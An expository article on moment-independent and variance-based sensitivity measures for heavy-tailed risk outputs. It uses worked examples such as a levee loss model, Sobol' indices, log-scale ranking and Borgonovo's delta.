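# Moment-independent sensitivity measures for heavy-tailed risk outputs

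## Heavy-tailed losses and what a sensitivity measure ranks

Sensitivity analysis studies how uncertainty in a model's inputs leads to uncertainty in its output. In risk analysis, the output is usually a loss, such as flood damage in euros or deaths in a pandemic. A sensitivity measure gives each input a number, which is used to rank the inputs by importance. The most common measures use the variance of the output, while moment-independent measures compare whole output distributions. (The moments of a distribution are the averages of the powers of its variable, and the mean and variance can be calculated from them.) The choice of measure matters a good deal when losses have a heavy tail, because a few rare outcomes can then account for most of the expected loss.

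### A small loss model

Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, use a small model of a protection system, which one can picture as a levee. If the largest load on the system over its lifetime stays below the system's capacity, the loss is zero. Otherwise

loss = cost factor × (load − capacity).

The model has four uncertain inputs:

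| Input | Meaning | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load | largest demand over the period | Gumbel, a standard model for maxima | M + 0.58 | 1.28 |
| M | location of the load distribution | normal | 7.5 | 1 |
| Capacity | load the system can withstand | lognormal | 10 | 1 |
| Cost factor | euros per unit of excess load | lognormal | 30 million | 10 million |

Monte Carlo simulation uses these inputs to approximate the output distribution of losses. A computer draws a random value for each input, calculates and records the loss, and repeats this, usually thousands of times. One run might draw a load of 11.2, a capacity of 10.1 and a cost factor of 28 million, for a loss of 30.8 million euros. The next might draw a load of 8.4 and a capacity of 9.7, for no loss. Recent models of AI risk use the same procedure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity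 Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), for example, applies it to nine cyberattack scenarios.

The cumulative distribution function F(y) of the output is the probability that the loss is at most y. Its slope is the density f(y), and the area under the density between two losses is the probability of a loss between them. Quantiles are given by the inverse of F. For example, the 99% quantile is the loss that only 1% of outcomes exceed. The mean, or expected loss, is the average loss over all outcomes. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root.

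In the levee model, about 85% of runs end without any loss, so the median loss is zero, but the expected loss is 5.31 million euros. Only the positive losses have a density, because the zero losses form a point mass. Expected losses can still be enough to choose between designs. Straub and colleagues compare this system with two stronger ones, whose mean capacities of 12 and 14 cut the expected loss to 0.84 and 0.12 million. The three systems cost 13, 15 and 17 million to build, so the middle one has the lowest total of construction cost and expected loss, at 15.84 million.

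### Heavy tails

The tail of a loss distribution is the part beyond some high quantile. In an exponential tail, the probability of exceeding a given loss falls by the same proportion with each additional million. A heavy tail falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, for a loss Y, P(Y > y) × e^(cy) has no upper bound as y grows, for every constant c > 0.

A loss is lognormal if its logarithm is normally distributed. Multiplying many independent factors tends to produce such losses, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a normal distribution. Risk models often multiply quantities, such as a frequency, a probability and a harm, so their outputs commonly look lognormal. The standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, determines the spread. The mean equals the median times e^(σ²/2), and the mean and variance are always finite.

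The simplest power law is the Pareto distribution, in which P(Y > y) = (m/y)^a for every y above a minimum loss m. Doubling any loss above m divides the probability of exceeding it by 2^a. The exponent a is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. If a is 2 or less, the variance is infinite; if a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too. The lognormal has no tail index, because its tail eventually falls faster than any power. Even so, power laws and lognormals both belong to a class of distributions whose extreme sums, as *Extreme proxies for causal identification* (2026) notes, come from one exceptionally large term rather than several moderately large ones.

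How much of the expected loss comes from rare outcomes? For the Pareto distribution, a fraction p = (t/m)^(−a) of outcomes exceeds a threshold t, and those outcomes supply a fraction (t/m)^(1−a) of the mean. Eliminating t gives a share of p^((a−1)/a) for the worst fraction p, a result that Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, derives for the distribution of wealth. For the lognormal the share is Φ(σ − z), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution and z its 1 − p quantile. These formulas, with the exponential for comparison, give:

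| Loss distribution | Expected loss ÷ median | Share from worst 1% | Share from worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.4 | 6% | 0.8% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 1.6 | 9% | 1.8% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 7.4 | 37% | 14% |
| Lognormal, σ = 3 | 90 | 75% | 46% |
| Power law, a = 1.5 | 1.9 | 22% | 10% |
| Power law, a = 1.1 | 5.9 | 66% | 53% |

The lognormal with σ = 3 has more of its mean in the worst 1% of outcomes than the power law with a = 1.1, but less in the worst 0.1%. The power law overtakes it only far out in the tail, where data are scarce. Simulated draws are scarce there too. In 1,000 runs, there is a 37% chance of drawing nothing from the worst 0.1%, which accounts for about half of the expected loss under both distributions.

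Real losses often appear to have tails this heavy. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collect published estimates of the tail index, which range from 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses and from 0.6 to 0.7 for both nuclear accidents and cyber losses. In one set of banks' operational losses, six of eight business lines had an index below 1. Newman reports the exponent of the density, which is one larger than the tail index, so his 1.80 for the intensity of wars between 1816 and 1980 corresponds to a tail index of 0.80.

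A tail index below 1 implies an infinite expected loss, but no real loss is infinite. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applies this point to wars, which cannot kill more people than are alive. This ceiling makes the mean finite, though still at least 1.5 times the average of the recorded wars. Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models, arguing that they often fit the data better, and warn that cutting off the tail can give varying or misleading results. With a power law where a = 0.8 and the minimum loss is 1, the expected loss is about 75 if losses are capped at a million and about 310 if they are capped at a billion. The ceiling is therefore an important input, even though hardly any simulated losses reach it.

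### Chance and lack of knowledge

The levee model mixes two kinds of uncertainty. The load is a matter of chance, because nobody can know in advance how high the worst flood will be, however well they understand the river. Risk analysts call this aleatory uncertainty. The levee's capacity, the cost factor and the location M have definite values that the analyst does not know but could narrow down with better surveys or longer records. This is epistemic uncertainty. The distinction has a long history in risk analysis. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as a set of triplets, each containing a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence, and then extended the definition to cover uncertainty about those entries.

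Suppose the analyst learns that M is 7.5, the capacity 10 and the cost factor 30 million. There is still a 92% probability of no loss and an 8% probability of a loss that averages about 31 million euros, so the expected loss is 2.4 million. If M is 9.5 instead, the expected loss rises to 15.8 million. Each combination of the three epistemic inputs has its own expected loss, and together these values form a distribution that describes the analyst's beliefs about the expected loss. This distribution has the same mean as the distribution of realised losses, 5.31 million, but the realised losses scatter much more widely, and most of them are zero.

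Straub and colleagues plot M against both the expected loss and the realised loss. The effect of M is easy to see in the first plot, but scatter from the load nearly hides it in the second, although the average loss at each value of M is the same in both. A sensitivity measure can therefore give M quite different scores for the two outputs. For decisions about research, Straub and colleagues prefer to average over chance before ranking, since no study can remove it. This is safe if the decision depends only on the expected loss, but not if the decision maker weighs a single ruinous loss more heavily than its share of the mean.

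Published results do not always make clear which distribution they show, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) does. It models AI-enabled attacks through the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the probability of success and the damage per success. All randomness in its simulations reflects uncertainty about these parameters, not variation from one outcome to the next, and the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average values. The upper end of the resulting distribution is thus a pessimistic estimate of the average year, which can be far milder than a bad year. The paper concludes that the method probably underestimates total risk if losses are fat-tailed, and it recommends modelling tail risks separately.

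### First-order and total Sobol' indices

The standard variance-based measures bear the name of the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. They start from the law of total variance, which splits the variance of the output Y, for any input Xᵢ, into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) + E[Var(Y | Xᵢ)].

The inner term E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average output at a given value of Xᵢ, with all other inputs still varying. If that average moves a lot as Xᵢ changes, the first part is large. The second part is the variance that remains, on average, after someone learns Xᵢ. The first-order Sobol' index is the first part as a share of the whole:

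Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

It is the share of output variance that learning Xᵢ alone would remove on average. The total index reverses the roles. Write X₋ᵢ for all the inputs except Xᵢ; then

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y).

This is the share of variance that remains on average when every input except Xᵢ is known.

If Y = 3X₁ + 2X₂ + X₃, where the inputs are independent and each has variance 1, then the variance of Y is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. Learning X₁ removes 9 of the 14, so its first-order index is S₁ = 0.64. The other two are S₂ = 0.29 and S₃ = 0.07. Each input's total index equals its first-order index. For X₁, this is because knowing X₂ and X₃ leaves a variance of 9, the same amount that learning X₁ removes. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) gives the general rule that an input's two indices are equal if and only if the output is a function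 of that input plus a function of all the others.

An input's first-order index can miss its effect when the model multiplies inputs together. In Y = X₁ + X₂X₃, where the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, learning X₂ alone doesn't change the expected value of Y, so its first-order index is 0. Its total index is 0.5, since half the variance comes from the product. The difference between the two indices measures interaction, which is common in loss models that multiply frequencies, probabilities and damages. Analysts mostly report these two indices because computing a separate one for every pair, triple and larger group of inputs would take too many. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022) points out that a model with ten inputs already has 45 pairs. Even the first-order and total indices can require many model runs. Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity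 analysis methods*, say that estimating one input's index to within 10% takes around 10,000.

### What a ranking is for

Factor prioritisation means finding which input to study first. *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) assigns this task the first-order index, which identifies the input whose exact value, if known, would reduce the variance most. To simplify a model, an analyst can use factor fixing, which means finding inputs that can be set to a constant with little effect on the output. This requires the total index, because an input with a first-order index of zero may still matter through interactions, as X₂ does above.

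Factor mapping identifies the inputs that lead to a particular region of the output, such as losses above a billion euros. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, describe a simple technique for this called Monte Carlo filtering. The analyst sorts the runs into those inside the region and those outside, then compares each input's values in the two groups. An input whose values differ sharply between the groups helps to determine whether an extreme loss occurs. People working on catastrophic risk often have this purpose in mind, even when the ranking they cite was built for prioritisation.

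A ranking also depends on the measure and on the output. Iooss and Lemaître illustrate this with a model of a river and a dyke. In a linear regression on 100 runs, dyke height accounts for 26% of the variance in how far the river overflows and 0% of the variance in total cost. But a screening method that changes one input at a time from many starting points ranks dyke height among the strongest influences on total cost. This is probably because a higher dyke prevents flood damage but costs more to build, and a straight line fitted to two opposing effects can be nearly flat.

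Variance also condenses a distribution into one number, and with a heavy tail, a few extreme runs can dominate that number, or it may not be finite. Borgonovo (2006), in *Measuring Uncertainty Importance*, found that variance-based and moment-independent measures agreed on which inputs were unimportant, but that the inputs that most influenced the variance were not necessarily those that most influenced the whole distribution. Such findings led risk analysts to look for measures that do not rely on variance, such as Borgonovo's delta.

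## How variance-based rankings miss the inputs behind extreme losses

A tail driver is an input whose value strongly changes the probability or size of extreme losses. It can have a very low Sobol' index if it changes the spread of the output but not the mean, if it has a heavy tail but a small scale, or if its effect comes almost entirely through multiplication by other inputs. For some loss distributions the variance is infinite, so the indices do not exist. The total index solves the problem of inputs that change the spread and partly helps with multiplication, but it does not help with small-scale inputs or infinite variance.

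### An input that changes the spread but not the mean

Let Y = V × Z, where Z is standard normal and V equals 1 or 10 with equal probability. V could be the state of a market, calm or turbulent, and Y the loss on an investment, with negative values representing gains. The average loss is zero in both states, so E[Y | V] is constant and the first-order index of V is 0. The variance of Y is 1 when V is 1 and 100 when V is 10. The overall variance is the average of the two, 50.5, so learning V does not reduce the variance on average.

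Yet practically every loss above 20 comes from the turbulent state, V = 10. In that state, a loss above 20 requires only a Z above 2, which has a probability of 2.3%. In the calm state, it requires a Z above 20, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁹.

The total index does reveal V's importance in this case. Z has a first-order index of 0.60, because E[Y | Z] = 5.5Z has a variance of 30.25. With only two inputs, the total index of V is the remaining 0.40, which is too large for anyone to discard V. The total index is less informative if the turbulent state is rare. If V equals 10 only once in a thousand draws, its total index falls to 0.07, although 99.9% of losses above 5 still come from that state.

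Borgonovo, Castaings and Tarantola, in *Moment Independent Importance Measures*, point to the same behaviour in the Ishigami function, a standard test case for sensitivity analysis:

Y = sin X₁ + 7 sin² X₂ + 0.1 X₃⁴ sin X₁,

with each input uniform between −π and π. X₃ has a first-order index of 0, because sin X₁ averages zero whatever the value of X₃. The output can reach 17.7, but the first two terms together never exceed 8. Any output above 12 needs a value of X₃ in the outermost fifth of its range. Here too the total index, at 0.24, shows that X₃ matters.

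Borgonovo and colleagues also object to treating variance as a synonym for uncertainty. In their example Y = e^(X₁) |sin X₂|, where X₁ and X₂ are normal with means 1 and 2 and variance 1. Someone who learns that X₂ equals 1 knows more than before, but the variance of the output goes up, from 20.6 to 24.4 by exact calculation. (The paper prints lower figures, 11.18 and 12.58, which agree on the direction.)

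Narukawa, Guichard and Takata (2026), in *Uncertainty Importance Evaluation in Probabilistic Risk Assessment Using Wasserstein Distance*, measure how far the quantiles of the output move when an input takes a known value. The average squared movement equals the squared change in the mean plus a remainder for changes in spread and shape. Averaged over the input, the squared change in the mean equals Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]), the numerator of the first-order index, so that index leaves out the whole remainder. In one of their tests, 1% of a standard normal distribution moves to a bump centred on 5. The mean shifts by only 0.05, and most of the effect is in the remainder.

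### A small heavy-tailed term beside a large ordinary one

When a model simply adds its inputs, the first-order and total indices are equal, so the total index cannot help. Let Y = X₁ + X₂, where X₁ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and X₂ is a positive loss with

P(X₂ > x) = (1 + x)^(−3).

This is a power-law tail with index 3. X₂ has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.75, against a variance of 100 for X₁, so both of its indices are 0.75/100.75, or 0.7%. Most analysts would set X₂ to a constant and move on. But the chances that each term exceeds a given level on its own are:

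| Level | X₁ alone | X₂ alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 9,300 |
| 40 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 69,000 |
| 60 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 227,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 1.03 million |

The probability that Y exceeds 100 is about 1.03 in a million. Setting X₁ to 0 would remove 99.3% of the variance but lower this probability only to 0.97 in a million. Setting X₂ to its mean would lower it to about 10⁻²³. The level that is exceeded once in a million draws is 99 for X₂ alone and 101 for the sum.

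The variance ranking works well for losses around 20, nearly all of which come from X₁. X₂ becomes the main source of losses at a threshold slightly above 40, or four standard deviations of X₁. Whether the ranking is misleading therefore depends on which losses matter to the reader, and the indices don't show where this threshold is.

The example illustrates a general result. A tail is regularly varying if it follows a power law, apart from a factor that changes very slowly, such as a logarithm. For independent terms with such tails, the probability that the sum exceeds a high level is approximately the sum of the probabilities that each term exceeds it. As the level rises, the term with the smallest tail index contributes nearly all of that total. Leimenstoll and Schienle (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Causal Effects in Extremes under General Conditions*, use this result and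 add that, when the sum is extreme, the lighter-tailed term keeps roughly its ordinary distribution. In the example, the mean of X₁ among outputs above 100 is about 3, less than a third of a standard deviation from its usual value of 0.

Probabilists call the pattern in which one term dominates a heavy-tailed sum the principle of a single big jump. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) examines when it holds, and *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) notes its importance for modelling ruin after catastrophic events. Light-tailed sums usually behave differently. If two independent normal terms with the same spread add up to 100, the most likely split is 50 and 50.

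Under the Basel II rules, banks could use their own models to set capital against a 99.9% quantile of operational losses. Kato (2011), in *Theoretical Sensitivity Analysis for Quantitative Operational Risk Management*, works out how much a new source of loss raises such an extreme quantile. If the new loss has a tail index more than 1 above that of the existing losses, the quantile rises by roughly the new loss's mean, and its variance hardly matters. If its index is higher by less than 1, the increase keeps growing with the quantile, and the bank needs to know the tail of the new loss. If the indices are equal, neither loss dominates. For example, when two independent losses have the same distribution and a tail index of 2, an extreme quantile of their sum is about 1.4 times that of either one.

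Multiplication has a counterpart called Breiman's lemma, which *Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution* (2017) sets out. Let R and Z be independent and positive. R has a regularly varying tail with index a, and Z has a tail light enough for the average of Z to a power slightly above a to be finite. The product RZ then has tail index a as well, and for large x

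P(RZ > x) ≈ E[Z^a] × P(R > x).

*Foundations of regular variation on topological spaces* (2025) extends the lemma to cases where Z is a vector or a more general random object.

The heavy-tailed factor determines how fast the tail falls, as the heaviest term does in a sum, but the lighter factor still affects how likely extreme losses are. If a is 1.5 and Z is lognormal with median 1 and σ = 1, then E[Z^1.5] is 3.1, so uncertainty about Z triples the probability of every extreme loss compared with fixing Z at its median. In the extreme runs, Z is typically about 4.5 times its median. Both factors of a product can be tail drivers, even if only one has a power-law tail.

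### Products of lognormal inputs

If a model multiplies lognormal inputs, its Sobol' indices have exact formulas. Let Y = X₁ × X₂ × … × Xₙ, where the inputs are independent and the logarithm of Xᵢ has variance sᵢ². Once Xᵢ is known, the expected output is Xᵢ times the means of the other inputs, so

Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / E[Y]² = Var(Xᵢ) / E[Xᵢ]² = e^(sᵢ²) − 1.

The last step uses the mean and variance of a lognormal. The output is lognormal too, and the variance of its logarithm is the sum of the sᵢ², written Σ below. The same step therefore gives Var(Y) / E[Y]² = e^Σ − 1, and dividing one by the other yields

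Sᵢ = (e^(sᵢ²) − 1) / (e^Σ − 1).

For the total index, one subtracts the share of variance that all the other inputs explain together:

Tᵢ = 1 − (e^(Σ − sᵢ²) − 1) / (e^Σ − 1).

With three inputs whose log-variances are 1, 1 and 4, Σ is 6 and the formulas give:

| Input | First-order index | Total index | Share of log-variance | Multiple of its median in a 1-in-1,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.004 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 3.5 |
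| X₂ | 0.004 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 3.5 |
| X₃ | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 155 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.14, and interactions account for the other 0.86. The last column shows the typical value of each input when the output is at its 99.9% quantile. Fixing X₁ at its median would cut the probability of exceeding that quantile from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,800, even though its first-order index of 0.004 makes it look irrelevant.

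Both indices still rank the inputs correctly here, because in a product of lognormals the input with the larger log-variance always has the larger first-order index and the larger total index. But the sizes of the scores are misleading. X₃ looks 31 times as important as X₁ by the first-order index and 1.6 times as important by the total index. An analyst who drops every input with a first-order index below 1% would drop X₁ and X₂. Total indices are hard to tell apart because they cluster near 1. Inputs with log-variances of 4 and 9 have very different effects on the tail, but in a product of the two their total indices are 0.98 and nearly 1.

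The first-order indices of a product of lognormal inputs shrink very fast as inputs are added. Borgonovo and colleagues compare a product of equal lognormal inputs, each with a log-variance of 1, with a sum of equal normal inputs. With two inputs, the first-order index of each is 0.27 in the product and 0.5 in the sum. With five, it is 0.012 in the product and 0.2 in the sum. The formula gives 0.00008 for a product of ten, so all ten first-order indices together explain less than a thousandth of the variance. The total index of each input in the product levels off at 0.63 as inputs are added.

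Similar numbers arise when a disaster requires several conditions to coincide. *Higher order Sobol' indices* (Owen, Dick and Chen, 2013) analyses functions that equal 1 if every input falls in its own small interval and 0 otherwise. Suppose an accident happens only if three independent safeguards fail, with probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. The paper's formulas give first-order indices of 0.0009, 0.0009 and 0.0099, and total indices of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.99. An accident is still unlikely when one safeguard is known to have failed, because the others will probably hold, but it is impossible if any safeguard works.

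### When the variance is infinite or barely finite

All these examples have a finite variance, but a power-law loss with a tail index of 2 or less does not, so its Sobol' indices are undefined. Kato states the general rule that the average of the m-th power of a loss is infinite if m exceeds the tail index.

Software will still print an index when the output's variance is infinite, because the variance of any finite sample is finite. Suppose Y is the sum of two independent inputs with the same distribution and a tail index of 1.5. By symmetry, each should get half of the variance. But the few largest draws make up most of the sample variance, and which input they come from is a matter of chance, so a second simulation could reverse the ranking. More runs do not help, because they also produce larger draws. As the number of runs grows, the probability that one input gets more than three-quarters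 of the sample variance approaches 36%.

If the tail index lies between 2 and 4, variance-based indices exist but their estimates are erratic. The usual margin of error for a sample variance depends on the average fourth power of the loss, which is infinite in this range. Halving the error takes about 32 times as many runs when the tail index is 2.5, whereas it normally takes four times as many.

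The heavy-tailed term X₂ in the earlier sum has a tail index of 3, so it falls in this range. The largest 0.1% of its values contribute 27% of its mean square, and a sample of 1,000 runs will often contain none of them. The estimated share of the sum's variance due to X₂ will therefore usually be even lower than the true 0.7%.

### Ranking on a logarithmic scale

Risk analysts met these difficulties early in their work on fault trees. A fault tree is a diagram used to calculate the frequency of a top event, such as damage to a reactor core, from the failures of individual components. The calculation multiplies the components' failure probabilities if several must fail together, and approximately adds them if any one failure is enough. If the failure rates are very uncertain, the frequency of the top event can span several orders of magnitude.

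*A Robust Measure of Uncertainty Importance* (Iman and Hora, 1990) compares three ways to rank the events in such a tree. The first is the expected reduction in the variance of the top-event frequency if an event's uncertainty were resolved, which is the first-order index before division by the total variance. The second is the same reduction for the logarithm of the frequency, and the third uses shifts in the quantiles of the frequency. *Fighting the Curse of Sparsity* (Plischke and Borgonovo, 2020) quotes Iman and Hora's judgment that the logarithmic version "produces a reliable ordering" but that its results "do not readily translate back to a linear scale".

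Taking the logarithm of the output turns the product in the lognormal example into a sum, which removes the interactions. The three inputs then account for one-sixth, one-sixth and two-thirds of the variance of the log output. The logarithm also turns a power-law tail into an exponential one, which has a finite variance, so estimates converge quickly.

But a ranking on the log scale shows which input best explains the order of magnitude of the loss. On that scale, the step from 1,000 euros to 1 million counts as much as the step from 1 million to 1 billion. Suppose a firm's routine loss is either 1,000 euros or 1 million, with equal probability, and there is a separate 1% chance of a catastrophe that costs 1 billion. The catastrophe accounts for 95% of the expected loss and more than 99.99% of the variance. On the log scale, however, most of the variation is between losses of 1,000 euros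 and 1 million. The routine loss therefore has a first-order index of 0.91 and the catastrophe one of 0.08, which would lead the firm to study the wrong input.

Plischke and Borgonovo point out that an analyst whose ranking changes after a transformation has to decide which scale matters to the people using the model. The log scale isn't always an option, because most runs of the levee model end with zero loss and zero has no logarithm. Adding a small constant to every loss makes the logarithm defined, but the ranking can then depend on the constant. These problems led to analysts' interest in measures that give the same answer on both scales.

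### The defence of variance

In the product of lognormals, both Sobol' indices rank the strongest tail driver first. *Quantile based global sensitivity measures* (2016) therefore goes too far in claiming that existing methods, including the variance-based one, cannot identify the inputs most important for extreme outputs.

Variance also gives extreme outcomes a lot of weight because it squares each distance from the mean, so a loss 10 times as far from the mean counts 100 times as much. For a lognormal loss with σ = 2, the worst 1% of outcomes supply 37% of the expected loss but 95% of the average squared loss. The worst outcomes determine almost all of the variance of such a loss, so an input that explains much of the variance must have a large effect on some of them. But an input can have a large effect on the worst outcomes without explaining much of the variance. In the sum of a normal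 and a power-law term, this can happen when the power-law term is usually small and its large values are too rare to add much to the variance, even when squared.

Sobol' indices also have practical advantages. When a model's inputs are independent, the indices split the variance of its output into shares that add up to 1. Owen and colleagues stress how convenient it is to estimate the indices directly from averages of model outputs, without first estimating each component. Cousin, Janon and colleagues (2014), in *On the consistency of Sobol indices with respect to stochastic ordering*, show that under certain conditions on the model, the indices behave coherently when an input's distribution becomes more spread out. They reasonably present this as a reason to use the indices "as one indicator among others".

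It is less clear that the square is the right weight. Someone who wants to minimise expected loss would weight each loss by its size, and someone who fears losses above a threshold would count only those. Variance can also be a poor guide to choice. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a theorem by Cox showing that decisions based on mean and variance can violate the rule that a higher chance of a fixed gain is better. For example, a free ticket paying 1 euro with probability 0.1 has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.09. A person who values gambles at the mean minus twice the variance would value the ticket at −0.08 and turn it down.

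Using a higher power than the square would put still more weight on the extremes. Owen and colleagues develop such indices, replacing the squares in the first-order index with a power p:

E[(E[Y | Xᵢ])^p] − E[Y]^p.

With p = 2, this is the familiar Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]). With p = 4, in a product of positive inputs, it gives more weight to inputs that are skewed towards high values or prone to extreme ones. But it is then finite only if the tail index is above 4. It is infinite for the heavy-tailed term in the earlier sum, whose tail index is 3, and estimates of it would keep growing with the number of runs.

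## Borgonovo's delta: the average shift in the output density

Delta measures how far the output's density moves, on average, when someone learns the value of one input. Borgonovo proposed it for probabilistic risk assessment in *A new uncertainty importance measure* (2007). The paper assumes that a decision maker's knowledge of an output consists of its whole distribution. Variance summarises that knowledge fully only if the output is normally distributed or the decision maker has quadratic utility, and heavy-tailed losses are far from normal. Delta never exceeds 1, even for a power law with infinite variance, and it has the same value for a loss as for its logarithm.

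### From one conditional density to an average

In the earlier model of an investment loss, Y = V × Z, the market is equally likely to be calm (V = 1) or turbulent (V = 10). The conditional density of Y is normal with mean zero in both cases, with a standard deviation of 1 in a calm market and 10 in a turbulent one. The unconditional density is the average of these two densities, and has a tall peak at zero and long, low tails.

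The area between the unconditional density and the conditional density is 0.80 for both the calm and the turbulent market. Delta is half the average area, so it is 0.40, whereas the first-order Sobol' index of V is 0.

In general, the area for an input Xᵢ with a known value x is

s(x) = ∫ |f(y) − f(y | Xᵢ = x)| dy,

where f(y) is the unconditional density and f(y | Xᵢ = x) the conditional one. Delta averages this area over the distribution of Xᵢ and halves it:

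δᵢ = ½ E[s(Xᵢ)].

Halving the average area between the densities puts delta on a scale from 0 to 1. Each density has an area of 1 beneath it, so two densities that do not overlap have an area of 2 between them.

Half the area between two densities is their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. In the investment model, a gain or loss of more than 2.16 has a probability of 43% overall but 3% in a calm market. No other event has a larger gap, so the distance is 0.40. Delta is thus the largest change in the probability of any event, averaged over the possible values of the input.

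In *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent and reliability-oriented sensitivity measures*, Derennes, Morio and Simatos (2019) define delta using the total variation distance. This extends delta to outputs without an ordinary density, such as the levee losses, most of which are exactly zero. If an engineer learns that the levee's capacity is 12, the probability of no loss rises from 85% to 98% and the density of every positive loss falls, so the distance is 0.13.

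### A worked example, corrected

Borgonovo illustrates the calculation with an output between 0 and 1 and an input that takes four values with equal probability. All the densities are beta densities, where Beta(a, b) is proportional to y^(a−1) (1 − y)^(b−1) and has mean a/(a + b). The unconditional density is Beta(1, 3), or 3(1 − y)².

For the input's first value, the conditional density is Beta(2, 3), or 12y(1 − y)². The two curves cross where 12y = 3, at y = 0.25. The output is below 0.25 with a probability of 0.578 under the unconditional density and 0.262 under the conditional one. The difference, 0.316, is half the area between the curves. The same steps for the other three values give:

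| Conditional density | Mean | Curves cross at | Area | Half the area | Half the area, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 3) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Beta(5, 3) | 0.63 | 0.41 | 1.38 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Beta(7, 3) | 0.70 | 0.48 | 1.58 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| Beta(9, 3) | 0.75 | 0.53 | 1.69 | 0.85 | 0.29 |

The areas agree with the rounded ones in the paper (0.6, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.7). Half their average is 0.66, but the paper gives a delta of 0.75. That is the highest delta possible for an input with four equally likely values, and it would require four conditional densities that do not overlap.

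A more serious problem is that the example's unconditional density, Beta(1, 3), is inconsistent with its conditional densities. An unconditional density must be the average of the conditional densities, weighted by the probabilities of the input's values, but Beta(1, 3) has a mean of 0.25, which is lower than all four conditional means. The true average has a mean of 0.62, and using it instead gives the corrected column above and a delta of 0.26. The definition of delta is unaffected, but anyone who uses the example to test software should expect 0.26 rather than the printed value.

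### Properties

Delta lies between 0 and 1. It cannot be negative because it is half an average of areas, and it cannot exceed 1 because the area between two densities is at most 2, the sum of the areas beneath them.

Delta is 0 exactly when the output is independent of the input. Under independence, the conditional density always equals the unconditional one. If the average area between the two densities is 0, they must coincide for almost every value of the input. The first-order index can be 0 even when the output depends on the input, as it is for V in the investment model.

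The definition also applies to groups of inputs. For a continuous output, the delta of all inputs together is 1, because they determine the output exactly, and a single point has no overlap with a continuous density. The maximum is lower for outputs with a point mass. In the levee model, learning all four inputs usually just confirms that there is no loss, which was already 85% likely. The joint delta is 1 − 0.85², or about 0.28, so a delta of 0.13 for a single input would be substantial.

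For a pair of inputs, Borgonovo gives the bounds

δᵢ ≤ δᵢⱼ ≤ δᵢ + δⱼ|ᵢ.

Here δᵢⱼ is the delta of the pair, and δⱼ|ᵢ is the average further shift from learning Xⱼ when Xᵢ is already known. The upper bound follows from the triangle inequality, because the distance from the unconditional density to the density given both inputs cannot exceed the distance by way of the density given Xᵢ alone. The lower bound holds because the density given Xᵢ alone is an average of the densities given both inputs, and averaging cannot increase the mean distance from the unconditional density. If the output is independent of Xⱼ given any value of Xᵢ, then δⱼ|ᵢ = 0 and δᵢⱼ = δᵢ.

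Delta remains well defined when the inputs are correlated, since it requires only their joint distribution. It then measures how informative an input is about the output, which may differ from the input's effect in the model. Suppose Y = X₁, and the inputs X₁ and X₂ are both normal with a correlation of 0.71. X₂ does not appear in the formula, yet its delta is 0.31, because learning X₂ narrows the range of plausible values for X₁. This value is useful for choosing what to study, but it would mislead someone deciding which inputs the model needs.

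### Why a change of scale makes no difference

Transformation invariance has a short proof, which Borgonovo and colleagues set out. Let W be an increasing function of the output Y, such as its logarithm. A small interval of Y corresponds to a small interval of W with the same probability, so f_W(w) dw = f_Y(y) dy. The same is true of the conditional densities. Hence

|f_W(w) − f_W(w | x)| dw = |f_Y(y) − f_Y(y | x)| dy,

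and the total areas are equal. In terms of events, a loss above 1 million euros is the same event as a base-10 logarithm above 6, so changing the scale cannot change its probability.

Derennes and colleagues use a formula that makes the invariance visible. It replaces each value of the input and output by its rank, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. If c(u, v) is the joint density of these ranks, known as the copula density, then

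δᵢ = ½ ∫∫ |c(u, v) − 1| du dv.

An increasing transformation preserves ranks, so it does not change delta. If the input and output are independent, c equals 1 everywhere and delta is 0. In *Moment-independent sensitivity analysis using copula*, Wei, Lu and Song therefore interpret delta as a measure of the dependence between an input and the output.

Invariance solves the problem of shrinking indices in products of lognormal inputs. The logarithm of such a product is a sum of normal terms, so the product and the sum have the same deltas. For n equal inputs with a variance of 1 (or a log-variance of 1 in the product), the values are:

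| Number of inputs | Delta of each, sum or product | First-order index, sum | First-order index, product | Sum of the deltas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.306 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.160 | 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.80 |
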